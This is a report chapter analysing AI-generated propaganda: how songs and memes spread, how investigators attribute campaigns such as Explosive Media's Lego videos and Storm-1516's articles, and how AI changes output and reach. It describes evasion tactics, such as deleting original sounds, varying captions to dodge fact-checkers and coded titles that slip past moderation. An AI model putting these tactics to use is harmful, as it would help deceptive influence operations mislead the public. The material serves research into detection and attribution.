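A song's play count is hard to interpret because people replay songs they like. Two million plays could come from 2 million people who each listened once or 100,000 fans who each listened 20 times. The first audience is larger, but the theory of repetition predicts a greater effect on the second. Streaming services know which is closer to the truth, but public play counts do not show it.

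Playlists can bring songs to people who did not look for them. Someone who listens to Russian rock while driving may hear the artillery song between two ordinary tracks and never check who recorded it. Background listening therefore exposes people who avoid political content to such songs, but they may take in less of the message because they barely listen to the words. Spotify has started to limit this exposure by excluding artists it labels as AI personas from its recommendations by default.

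TikTok users can put the sound from someone else's video in their own, so a song can spread without anyone choosing to listen to it. A war song might play behind a cooking clip, a soldier's selfie or a joke about homework. Each new video can reach that user's followers, who hear the chorus from someone they know. Because listeners are spread over all these videos, the play count of the original upload can be far lower than the song's total audience.

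The reuse of political songs online predates AI music. Wickström (2024), in *Songs of War*, studied songs that both sides published on social media early in the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and found that people reworked existing songs and turned them into memes. In February 2022, for example, the Ukrainian singer Andriy Khlyvnyuk filmed himself in Kyiv singing the old patriotic song "Oh, the Red Viburnum in the Meadow". The South African musician The Kiffness made a dance remix, and Pink Floyd built a single around the recording. With AI generators, anyone can produce a new chorus for others to reuse, without needing a singer.

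Marcus Bösch and Tom Divon examined how propagandists exploited TikTok sounds in the same war. They found that users reused sounds in coordinated campaigns and created audio templates that others could quickly copy. Some deleted the original sound to hide who had started the trend. This can make disputes like the one over the draft-evasion songs much harder to settle, since the first upload may be gone by the time a song is famous. Reused audio can also mislead viewers. An interviewee told ITV News that people film themselves in a fake field or in training, add the sound from another video and present the result as combat footage.

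Songs are harder to moderate than written posts. Singing, distortion and slang can defeat automatic transcription, and keyword filters miss irony and allusion. FDD's *Time to Stop the Music* (2026) found terrorist content on SoundCloud and, in a limited search, on seven other services, including Spotify and Apple Music. Sympathisers understood the coded words in titles and descriptions, but SoundCloud's moderation software apparently missed them. The study did not specifically examine AI music, but AI generators add to the problem by producing many versions of a song, each a slightly different recording.

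A harmless song can become offensive because of the words people sing to its tune. In 2023 and 2024, young Germans started to chant "Germany for the Germans, foreigners out" to the tune of "L'amour toujours", a love song by the Italian DJ Gigi D'Agostino. A video of people singing the slogan at a bar on the holiday island of Sylt caused a scandal in May 2024. By then the melody alone was enough to suggest the slogan, and the organisers of Munich's Oktoberfest banned the song. A filter that checks lyrics would not flag the original recording, and banning the tune everywhere would also affect people who just want to dance to it.

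## How campaigns are traced to those behind them

Attribution can mean identifying who posted a clip, who made it, who paid for it or who directed the campaign. Finding one of them may not identify the others, as with Ukraine's draft-evasion songs. The person who posted a clip is usually the easiest to find, because accounts leave records. Investigators identify the people who directed a campaign much less often, because orders and contracts mostly stay private.

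Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, divides the tracing of a campaign into stages. Analysts first identify traces, then group them into one operation, then connect the operation to an operator or sponsor. Deciding who is politically or legally responsible comes last. Scala calls the grouped traces an "information manipulation set", a term the French agency Viginum and the EU's diplomatic service already use for accounts, websites, themes and habits that seem to belong together. This grouping lets analysts follow a campaign such as Operation Overload for years without knowing who runs it. Scala warns that similarity alone doesn't prove coordination, because a genuine protest movement also produces many similar posts at the same time.

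### What investigators can use

Platforms have the best evidence about accounts. They can see the internet address and device behind each login, the phone number or email address used to register, and the payment details of anyone who buys advertisements. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency paid for some of its Facebook advertisements in roubles. If 40 accounts supposedly run by Texans all log in from one office in another country, the platform can be fairly sure that one organisation runs them. Finding out whom that organisation works for is harder. Operators can also hide their location, and outsiders usually have to rely on the platform's description of its records.

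Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour by finding and removing networks that work together under false identities, regardless of what they post. Since it began reporting on such networks, Meta has removed 53 that originated in Russia, 41 in Iran and 14 in China. The report also covers networks from France, Israel and Ukraine. Origin refers to the operators' location and does not establish that a government employed them. In some cases Meta also names organisations, as when it connects the long-running Doppelganger campaign of fake Western news to the Social Design Agency and to ANO Dialog, a Russian organisation with links to the state.

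AI companies can see what each account asked their tools to make. A log might contain a failed draft, a list of target countries or an instruction that a client pasted in, so it can show who made something and sometimes why. Langmoen reports in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* that OpenAI said Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent journalists and push anti-American stories. But a company's logs cover only its own tools, and no company has logs of what people make with downloaded models on their own computers.

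Anyone can search public sources such as old posts, credits, company registers and official filings. Kantz Feder (2026), in *The Offline Origins of Iranian 'Slopaganda'*, used an ethics declaration that the German far-right politician Udo Voigt made to the EU, which included the agenda of a 2018 conference in the Iranian city of Mashhad. The agenda listed clerics and officials affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard alongside the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin and figures from American alternative media. The document is good evidence that these people met and discussed themes that later appeared in Iranian AI videos, but it is no evidence that any of them commissioned one.

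Leaked documents are the most direct evidence of who paid for a campaign and who directed it. Hacked correspondence from the Social Design Agency, for instance, showed its staff reporting to the Russian Presidential Administration. However, the leaker chooses what to release and could add forgeries, and contractors have reason to exaggerate their work to a client.

Finally, investigators can examine the content itself. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), about a cyber attack on Ukraine, describes how analysts attributed the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures to North Korea's Lazarus Group by matching malware, domain names and internet addresses with earlier North Korean attacks. This kind of matching works less well for AI-generated videos. Custom malware may be used by only one group of hackers, but anyone can subscribe to a popular video generator, so two clips made with the same tool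 may come from unrelated people.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can best establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, registration and payment data | Platforms | Who posted, and whether one operator ran several accounts | Rarely public, and often stops at a contractor |
| Prompts and account data | AI companies | Who made the material, sometimes for what purpose | Covers only the company's own tools |
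| Credits, old posts, registers and filings | Anyone | Relationships between people and organisations | Knowing or working for someone is not the same as taking orders |
| Contracts, budgets and internal messages | Leakers, hackers, courts | Who paid and who directed | May be selective, forged or boastful |
| Leftover instructions, shared files, visual flaws | Anyone with copies | How the material was made | Many people use the same tools |

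### How investigators word their confidence

Analysts usually hedge their attributions because the evidence is rarely complete. American intelligence agencies have a written standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. They also rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the evidence. An analyst could call something likely with low confidence, meaning that the few available sources support that conclusion. Platforms, ministries and think tanks often use the same words without defining them, so "likely" may not mean the same thing in two reports.

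The choice of verb in an attribution matters as much as the choice of adverb. "Directed by" means that someone gave orders, while "linked to" could mean anything from a salary to a shared acquaintance. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* studied Bluesky posts with narratives "aligned with Iranian strategic interests". An American who opposes the war could write such a post without any contact with Iran.

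Scala also recommends judging confidence separately from severity, meaning the harm the campaign would do if the suspicion were correct. A weakly supported suspicion about a campaign against an election might justify close monitoring, but publicly accusing a government needs much stronger evidence, however serious the possible harm. Analysts should also be ready to revise a judgement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* updated the attribution of a persistent operation that the company was already tracking.

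### Explosive Media's links to the Iranian state

The Lego-style videos show how an attribution can grow firmer as people repeat it. Particle.news' *Pro-Iran AI Videos Cast Trump and Netanyahu as Lego Figures* reports that in March 2026 Graphika traced a viral clip to the Telegram channel Akhbar Enfejari, the group's Persian name. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the first account to share the clip claimed to have made it and displayed an Iranian location, but found no verified tie to state media. These findings established little beyond who had probably posted the clip.

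Later that year, RRM Canada used public sources to connect the group to Saeed Jalili, a hardline politician who represents Iran's supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council.

RRM Canada first judged that a man who had presented more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos was likely to be involved in producing its content. He had appeared since its earliest posts in June 2025. The judgment is reasonable, although a presenter can read a script without having any say in what else the group makes.

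The second connects him to the Lego films. An Instagram post of one of these films, from 17 March 2026, listed as a collaborator the personal account of a man who strongly resembles the presenter. Instagram requires an account to accept this label, so whoever ran his account agreed to it. A collaborator could have done anything from writing the film to helping promote it. RRM Canada matches the account's owner to the presenter by resemblance and does not describe any other check, such as comparing voices.

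Third, the owner of this account worked on Jalili's social media team during his unsuccessful presidential campaign in June 2024, and continued to appear often on Jalili's official Telegram and Instagram accounts afterwards. This is the strongest part of the argument because it relies on several public posts and suggests a relationship that lasted beyond the campaign.

In the fourth, the same man appeared on Jalili's Telegram channel and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. RRM Canada infers that Jalili or his associates probably agreed to this. If so, Jalili's team was promoting the group, which is stronger evidence of a link between them than one employee's past job.

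This promotion is also the weakest of the four steps, because its dates don't match. RRM Canada puts it in June 2025, but the endnotes cite an Instagram post from December 2024 and a Telegram post from January 2025, both from before the group supposedly opened its accounts on 25 June 2025. RRM Canada may have cited the wrong posts, or the man may have been promoting another project. Or the group may have started earlier than RRM Canada thought, since the BBC says its videos first appeared in early 2025. In that case, Jalili's channel would have been promoting the group almost from the beginning, and the evidence would be stronger than RRM Canada realised.

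Even if all four steps are correct, none of them shows that Jalili, the council or any other official ordered, paid for or approved a Lego film, though many readers will draw that conclusion. Jalili holds a state post, but he also leads a political faction with its own media people, and one of them could have helped to start a studio. RRM Canada's formal judgement that the group is "likely linked" to Jalili fits this evidence, but its opening statement that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state sounds stronger.

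The group denies any link to the state and asks supporters for cryptocurrency donations. The denial is weak evidence because a secretly funded studio would say the same thing as an independent one. Its representative's statements to the BBC are more useful because he had an obvious reason not to make them. After first denying that the group worked for the government, he called the government a "customer". In earlier Instagram messages, he had written that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. He said it was "honourable to work for the homeland".

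This evidence of payment fills part of the gap that RRM Canada left. It doesn't settle who directed the Lego films, because he did not say which projects the officials had commissioned. They could have been Farsi videos for an Iranian audience. A customer might also buy a finished film without influencing the script, as a television channel buys a documentary.

Internet access is another clue. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told McNeil that anyone in Iran with enough bandwidth to generate and upload such videos during the shutdown was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". A representative of the group making the videos later said he could speak to the BBC because the government had given him "journalist internet". RTÉ reasons that the authorities would have closed the group by now if it lacked their support. Both arguments show that the group had the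 government's permission, but the government could have tolerated useful volunteers without directing them.

The state has welcomed the work. PressTV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster, celebrated the group's appearance in that publication in *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026), but it would probably do the same for a popular independent studio.

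The evidence makes it very probable that Explosive Media operates with official permission and has done some paid work for officials. A personal connection to Jalili's circle is likely. Whether anyone in government chooses the subjects of the Lego films is unknown. Some journalists have made stronger claims. By July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* was calling the group "IRGC-linked" (linked to the Revolutionary Guard), though RRM Canada's evidence concerns Jalili, not the Guard.

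### YouTube networks that profit could explain

Some networks show much clearer signs of coordination but have no known sponsor. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* examined 26 channels that posted AI-made news in English and Russian about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts. The channels mixed real events with invented ones, such as the destruction of the port of Mykolaiv in a Russian attack. Five had AI-generated newsreaders at digital desks.

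DFRLab linked the channels to one another by their behavior and by signs of careless production. Some posted nearly identical videos with the same thumbnails, and several videos on one channel still carried the branding of another. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later restarted together. Several focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched to Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran. At least one left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions.

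All of this could happen without a government behind it. Someone following the audience would have reason to switch topics, and DFRLab thinks the channels may have been testing which conflicts drew the most engagement. If a channel earned one dollar per thousand views, a billion views would bring in a million dollars, and AI kept the cost of each video low.

DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not tell whether the owners received any of the money, because YouTube also runs advertisements on channels that earn nothing from them. Google's payment records would show whether the owners were paid, and to which accounts, but outsiders can't see them. Some of the nearly two billion views may come from earlier videos about something else. The total covers each channel's whole lifetime, and DFRLab suspects that the owners turned some older channels, one created in 2007, into content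 farms in 2025.

In *The Infinite Slop Machine*, Neylan, Nazari and colleagues found at least 29 similar YouTube accounts and linked them to more than 7,300 videos between March and December 2025. The accounts relied heavily on InVideo, a commercial video tool, and each typically posted about two videos a day. One group seemed to target Canadians with criticism of American tariffs. Another covered a wider range of subjects, and some videos reported naval clashes between the Philippines and Malaysia that both navies denied.

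A political motive is more plausible here than for the channels DFRLab studied, because the videos repeatedly portrayed the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia, as rising and the European Union as weakening. Neylan and colleagues compare the accounts with Shadow Play, an earlier pro-China campaign on YouTube that used similar methods. But successful methods are easy to copy, and a video about American tariffs probably attracted plenty of Canadian viewers in 2025. The researchers say the motive remains unclear.

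A business should drop a subject that stops attracting viewers, while a government sponsor who cares about the message may keep paying for it. Researchers could use this difference to tell the two apart by checking in public data whether each channel's topics follow its recent view counts. The test would not be decisive, because a contractor paid by views would behave like a business even if its client were a government.

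### Recovering the production process from the output

Content can reveal much more when producers are careless with text. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, and its CopyCop network, which Viginum and Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, had exposed in 2025. The study compared these articles with 2,385 by human journalists on similar subjects.

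The researchers used a language model to search the articles for traces of the instructions that had produced them, and found some on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these articles, 81 were written under a requested identity, often an expert "with over 30 years of experience". Another 42 contained stray bits of English, and another 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Emmanuel Macron. The 238 articles make up about 9 percent of the total, but nobody checked the search against human judgements, so the figures are approximate.

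One article still contained a ten-point checklist that the model had generated to confirm it had followed its instructions. These included rewriting an existing article in French without mentioning other media, condemning Macron, President Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. The source article was about the American sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the model worked all these opinions into its rewrite. The checklist marked an instruction about French economic problems as not applicable, but added that some economic criticism had been subtly included anyway.

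Icard and colleagues looked for the checklist's effects across the whole collection, because a single checklist could have been an exception. Quotations appeared in about 11 percent of the campaign's sentences, compared with 32 percent in the newspapers, which fits the checklist's instruction to leave out other media. Nearly 10 percent of the campaign's articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the newspaper articles. The campaign's articles were also more negative. Human-written propaganda might show some of these differences too, but the match with the written instructions suggests that the checklist was part of a general process.

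The researchers then tried to identify the model. Their method assumes that a language model rewriting a text changes AI-written text less than human text, because AI-written text already resembles what the model would produce. Insikt Group had named three versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely tools, and all three changed the campaign's articles less than the newspaper articles. But so did two Mistral models, which Insikt Group had not suspected, and the standard Mistral model showed the largest difference. One Google model changed the campaign's articles more than the newspaper articles. The test therefore supports the claim that the campaign used Llama 3 but can't rule out Mistral.

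Llama and Mistral models are free to download, and Insikt Group believed that the operators ran theirs on their own servers. If so, no AI company has logs of the work. The leaked instructions partly make up for this because they show what the operators wanted. They don't show who wrote the instructions or paid for the websites. Identifying those people still depends on the earlier investigations by Viginum and Insikt Group.

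### Why songs, memes and copycats are harder

Icard and colleagues' method needs a large amount of text and a mistake by the producer. A song doesn't contain the prompt that produced it, and its lyrics are too short for much statistical analysis. Investigators might find leftover instructions in the description beside a song or video, as DFRLab did, but an enthusiast who reposts a clip on another platform usually doesn't copy the description.

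Evidence from behaviour also helps less. Meta's rule covers deception by several accounts working together, so one person who posts a popular song under their own name does not break it. Covert networks are easier to detect. The Jerusalem Post reports a study of at least 61 accounts that had promoted Scottish independence, then switched to Iranian propaganda when the war broke out. The study attributes them to the Revolutionary Guard. Real Scottish nationalists would hardly all change subject at once, so the switch is good evidence that somebody controlled the accounts. But the channels DFRLab examined also changed subjects, apparently in search of viewers. An abrupt change can show that accounts are insincere, but not whether their motive is money or politics.

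Sincere fans, paid studios and government staff can all make nearly the same cultural material, which can make it hard to trace. Iranian diplomats openly posted AI memes of their own, including one in which a monstrous Epstein controls Trump, according to ISD. IBTimes UK points to another body, the state-linked Revayat-e Fath Institute, in discussing the problem of attributing Iran's Lego campaigns. RRM Canada also found a growing number of copycats.

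Coverage of a Milwaukee nurse who made pro-Iranian Lego-style videos shows how easily such cases get mixed up. The Israeli news site mako reports that he calls himself a "Lego journalist", which suggests a sincere enthusiast, although it is hard to tell from a self-description. Its headline promised to reveal who was behind "the Iranian Lego propaganda videos", as if one person had made them all, and NEWSru.co.il used a similar headline. Readers could conclude that Explosive Media was secretly an American or that the nurse worked for Tehran, but neither report establishes either claim.

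Shared themes don't identify a video's maker. Kantz Feder describes a pro-Iranian video from March 2026 that combined Epstein with the destruction of Baal, an ancient god who stood for moral decay. The previous month, people at state-organised rallies in Iran had burned effigies of Baal marked with a Star of David. At the same time, Dugin was writing about Epstein and Satanism, and some popular American podcasters were promoting similar ideas. The video's maker could have drawn on any of these sources.

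Payment and account records could help trace a song. A distributor or streaming service knows who receives the royalties, and the company behind a music generator knows which account made the recording. If one person had uploaded 300 of the 981 pro-Russian songs that Terrecon found, we would interpret the catalogue differently. But these records would show only who uploaded the songs and earned from them, not rewards such as a state grant or an invitation to perform.

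Mistaken attributions also do more harm when the material is cultural. Accusing an enthusiast of working for a hostile state can expose them to harassment, and treating a popular complaint as foreign propaganda can discredit people with a real grievance. Ukraine's draft-evasion songs raised this problem. Scala therefore wants analysts to write down alternative explanations, such as ordinary activism or satire, before choosing a response.

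### Who still publishes attributions

Several platforms, governments and research groups published attributions in 2026, but their coverage is uneven. Meta published a threat report for each quarter until May 2025, then switched to reports covering about half a year (Meta, 2026). The report for the second half of 2026 describes nine influence operations besides the Russian ones connected with Doppelganger, and Meta shares technical indicators from its cases so that others can look for the same operators. OpenAI still reports on accounts that misuse its models. X, which hosted most of the Iranian embassies' jokes, stopped publishing the large archives of state-backed posts that Twitter had released before Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

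Among governments, France's Viginum publishes technical reports, and Canada's foreign ministry published the Explosive Media findings. The United States has withdrawn from much of this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its mandate expire, and the government shut its successor in April 2025. The FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence in February 2025. Partly as a result, the most detailed public attribution of a campaign aimed mainly at Americans came from Canada.

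Outside government, DFRLab, ISD, CeMAS, Graphika and Alliance4Europe, the organisation behind much of *The Infinite Slop Machine*, published or contributed to investigations in 2026. They mostly work from public posts, so they are better at showing that accounts belong together than at finding out who pays for them. Music gets the least attention, and it is still unclear who was behind most of the songs in Terrecon's catalogue.

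## What AI changes about scale

Terrecon's figure of 981 songs measures output, not audience size, and accounts of AI propaganda "at scale" often confuse the two. Scale can mean the cost of each item, the number of items, the speed of response to events, the number of languages and versions, or the size of the audience. AI has clearly changed the first four, but there is much less evidence that it enlarges audiences.

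### Cost per item

The usual baseline for scale is Russia's Internet Research Agency. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people there published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 campaign, or about two and a half each. The staff must have produced more than that, since the agency posted 10.4 million tweets over several years.

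One person in rural Bangladesh recently did the work of a small newsroom, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The person wrote a program that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. At least 100 batches produced 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which other software turned into audio and video for rural supporters with limited literacy.

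Costs are mostly unknown, but interviews show where makers save labour. Daepp and colleagues held 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke to fact-checkers, officials, journalists and others who defend against manipulation. In India, just after that year's election, they also interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make political content. Their findings about makers' motives therefore come from India, and from people willing to talk to a team led from Microsoft, which someone who makes deceptive videos for a living would be less likely to do.

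Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant from northern India, could take jobs anywhere in the country because local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. Another consultant used prompts to make videos out of messages that would once have been text or a still picture. But Indian campaigns still paid people to post the material because the labour was cheap.

The makers often used AI openly because they could lose more by hiding it than they spent on the tool. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, stopped making deepfakes for a while after a fake video of a Bollywood actress caused an outcry, and later put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who built a marketing business on a popular Instagram page, expected to lose clients if they caught him deceiving people. Shrivastav made a picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph, and thought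 the message still got through.

These risks matter most to people with a reputation and a business to protect. An anonymous account or a foreign government has less to lose, yet Explosive Media also chose an obviously artificial style, so cartoons probably have other advantages, such as making a generator's mistakes less noticeable. Even a small fee can deter makers if it identifies them. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones made with the tool ElevenLabs after it began charging a dollar a month, which tied each user to a payment account.

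State propagandists also use AI for office work that audiences never see. Anthropic found people in three Iranian state institutions asking Claude for campaign plans, doctrine manuals and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, and to score radio staff when deciding whom to dismiss. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and to polish work reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports, although it refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

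Counts of posts don't include these savings, so they may understate how much AI helps. But the companies' reports are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic's report covers little of the work that goes into a cartoon or song. Operators also combine tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

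### Number of items

The best before-and-after comparison comes from the Russian-linked website DC Weekly. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article from the first day of the new wording included a note that GPT-3 had generated it.

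Daily output then rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline, because a comparison with the two slower months before the switch would have exaggerated the increase.

Copying articles was already almost free, so the site can't have grown by saving on writers' wages. AI seems to have widened its choice of sources instead. The AI could translate Russian state media and rewrite Fox News stories with a more cynical slant, and according to leaked notes, it also scored stories for importance. A measure of topic variety rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers can't rule out that other changes inside the operation contributed, and the Hamas attack on Israel, 17 days after the switch to AI, gave every news site more to publish.

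Most other counts have no earlier period for comparison. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* cites more than a thousand Russian AI-generated videos found by the detection company Sensity AI. Wang writes in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that Taiwan's National Security Bureau reportedly detected over 500,000 posts linked to China in early 2025 that were "AI-generated or manipulated", a category that could include ordinary photo editing.

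Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026 used AI to add pictures and translations and behaved more like people, but did not flood the platform. This does not contradict the evidence from DC Weekly, because a website can publish as much as its owner likes, while an X account that posts hundreds of times a day risks removal.

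### Speed of response

AI probably helps most with jokes and songs by making them faster to produce, since they lose their point when the news moves on. Explosive Media's films, made in a day, are the clearest example. AI saves less time on spliced footage like the White House's war videos, which editors could assemble quickly without it.

AI also makes it faster to respond to events with text. Shortly before Taiwan's 2024 election, a mistranslated government alert described a passing satellite as a missile, and a burst of AI-reworded posts followed. Anthropic found an employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster using Claude to turn newswire and defence ministry material into captions and voice-over scripts for live television.

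Publishing quickly can expose an operation. On 11 September 2025, sites in a network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which helped to show that someone was coordinating them. Other operators have little use for speed. A Bangladeshi operator wrote a program to schedule YouTube videos a month ahead, so many of the videos could not have responded to news from the week they appeared. Nobody seems to have measured how long campaigns took to respond to events before and after they adopted AI generators, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

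### Languages and versions

Defenders in Taiwan used to spot Chinese operations by mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified characters into Taiwan's traditional ones, but AI has made that clue less reliable. Ethan Tu, who founded a popular Taiwanese forum and an AI laboratory, told Daepp and colleagues about accounts that argued in Chinese on the forum and in fluent English about American politics at the same time. Tu thought real Taiwanese users could not switch so quickly. AI is still weaker in many of India's smaller languages, though.

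The French agency's network published in about 20 languages. It also rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which Anthropic took as a sign that the network served paying clients rather than a cause of its own. One of the Iranian operations planned to use 20 languages, but Anthropic observed only six. The number of languages is a poor measure of success, because a fluently translated joke may still mean nothing to its new audience.

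AI can also produce many versions of a message in one language. A Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous praise for a minister, and used the same template to advertise shops. Video makers in India adapted their videos to viewers' caste and occupation. An Indian influencer said varied captions help a campaign make a hashtag trend, because fact-checkers notice identical ones.

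Daepp and colleagues cite the experiment by Dash and colleagues as evidence that reworded posts create a false impression of consensus better than copied ones, but the difference in that experiment could have been due to chance. The evidence is stronger that rewording helps posts avoid detection.

### Audience reached

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (2025) reviewed nine operations that used AI and found that faster production had brought neither good quality nor much engagement. The faults included broken text, stiff presenters and profile pictures that still had a generator's watermark. The reviewed material included AI-made cartoons about the Moldovan president's party, which the Russia-aligned Operation Undercut spread before the 2025 election. Graphika saw engagement almost only from accounts that already amplified the operation.

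Shadow Play, the pro-China YouTube network, made more than 4,500 videos that gained 120 million views, an average of about 27,000 each. Some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts, so Graphika concluded that the network had failed to win organic engagement. Comments are an imperfect test, since many people watch videos without commenting. Graphika could also study only operations that somebody had exposed, and a campaign with better material might be harder to find.

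Anthropic rated most of its cases on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories reflect how far an operation spreads.

| Operation | What operators used Claude for | Where the material appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan pro-government posts | Batches of 50 tweets | One platform, mostly among fake accounts | 1 |
| French agency's network | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Its own 70 or so sites and their X accounts | 2 |
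| Malaysian election platform | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | Several platforms, without spreading to real communities | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans and posts in six languages | Iranian messaging apps and other platforms | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Briefings, scripts and posts | Daily radio, Telegram and local news sites | 4 |

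The operation that produced the most articles did not spread as widely as several smaller ones. The Russian operation did best because it had a radio station, which the mercenary Wagner Group set up in 2017, before these AI tools existed. Anthropic likewise found that state broadcasters brought the widest genuine audiences, and that most of the other content drew little or no real engagement.

Campaigns can also buy an audience, or the appearance of one. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes Pentagon campaigns that have reached millions of people through paid advertising. An operator of the Malaysian platform asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Among Iran-aligned Bluesky posts, CSIS found that those about divisions within the United States and among its allies tended to have larger reach.

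Some AI-made falsehoods become popular. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times. Using a model of how false claims cause harm, they judged that 46 could contribute to serious consequences such as unrest, abuse or financial loss, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. Of those 66, 19 dealt with trivial subjects and 24 were believed by too few people to matter.

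The sample probably overstates the typical item's audience, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading. It is also unclear how much of the sample was made with AI, since the fact-checkers were sure AI was involved in only 33 cases and almost sure in another 13. The study supports the claim that views and harm are separate things more strongly than the claim that AI has increased either.

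### Was supply ever the limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that anyone who wanted false stories could already find more than they could read, and that most people see few of them because they prefer mainstream sources. They therefore expected a larger supply to attract few additional readers.

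AI can easily add more music than people have time to hear. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that the detection tool SH Labs analysed more than a million songs released in July 2026. It classed 23.2 percent as entirely AI-generated and 15.3 percent as partly so, which makes at least 385,000 songs. At three minutes each, they would take more than two years to play without a break. The 981 songs in Terrecon's catalogue equal about a quarter of one percent of that total.

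These shares depend on a detector whose maker has an interest in promoting it. Among the songs it classed as AI-generated, submitters had labelled 31 percent as not AI-made. Some submitters were probably lying, but the detector may also have misjudged some human recordings.

The argument about supply assumes that propaganda has to attract willing readers. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave Daepp and colleagues a different account, comparing floods of posts before an election to a cyber attack that overloads a website. Such posts succeed if they crowd out other discussion, even if nobody likes them. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed researchers who traced Storm-1516's invented stories about President Zelensky from social media to Google searches. Searches are good evidence that a story got attention, but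 people also search for stories they doubt.

Daepp and colleagues also point out that sexual deepfakes and AI-generated scam advertisements have become common. Their makers rarely care about their public reputation, and scammers are breaking the law anyway. So the shortage of political deepfakes in 2024 may have had less to do with demand already being met than with makers' fear of consequences. This explanation fits Indian influencers, but it doesn't show that a foreign campaign without such fears would find an audience.

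DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The Iranian films fit this position well. There was already plenty of commentary on the war and plenty of Iranian propaganda, but Iran lacked funny material in English about that day's news, and AI helped a small team supply it. Coda Story's *Memeification and digital slop* notes that faked footage was far from the dominant format among the war clips, and that many played up their artificiality.

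Simon, Altay and Mercier are probably right about generic material, such as another fake news site or patriotic ballad. Their argument is weaker for timely jokes, which can't be stockpiled. But American opinion of the war barely moved after AI removed a limit on producing them, even though millions of people were already looking for material about the war.

### From views to changed opinions

A rough calculation shows how much a view count differs from the number of people persuaded. It starts with the 83 million views the Canadian government counted for Explosive Media's Lego-style films in March 2026. Every later step rests on an assumption, and other reasonable assumptions would change the answer severalfold.

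| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 83 million | Canadian government's count |
| Views by people who took something in | 62 million | **Assumed:** a quarter were automated or ended within seconds |
| Different people | 15.6 million | **Assumed:** four views each |
| People open to change | 4.7 million | **Assumed:** 30 percent, the rest having firm views |
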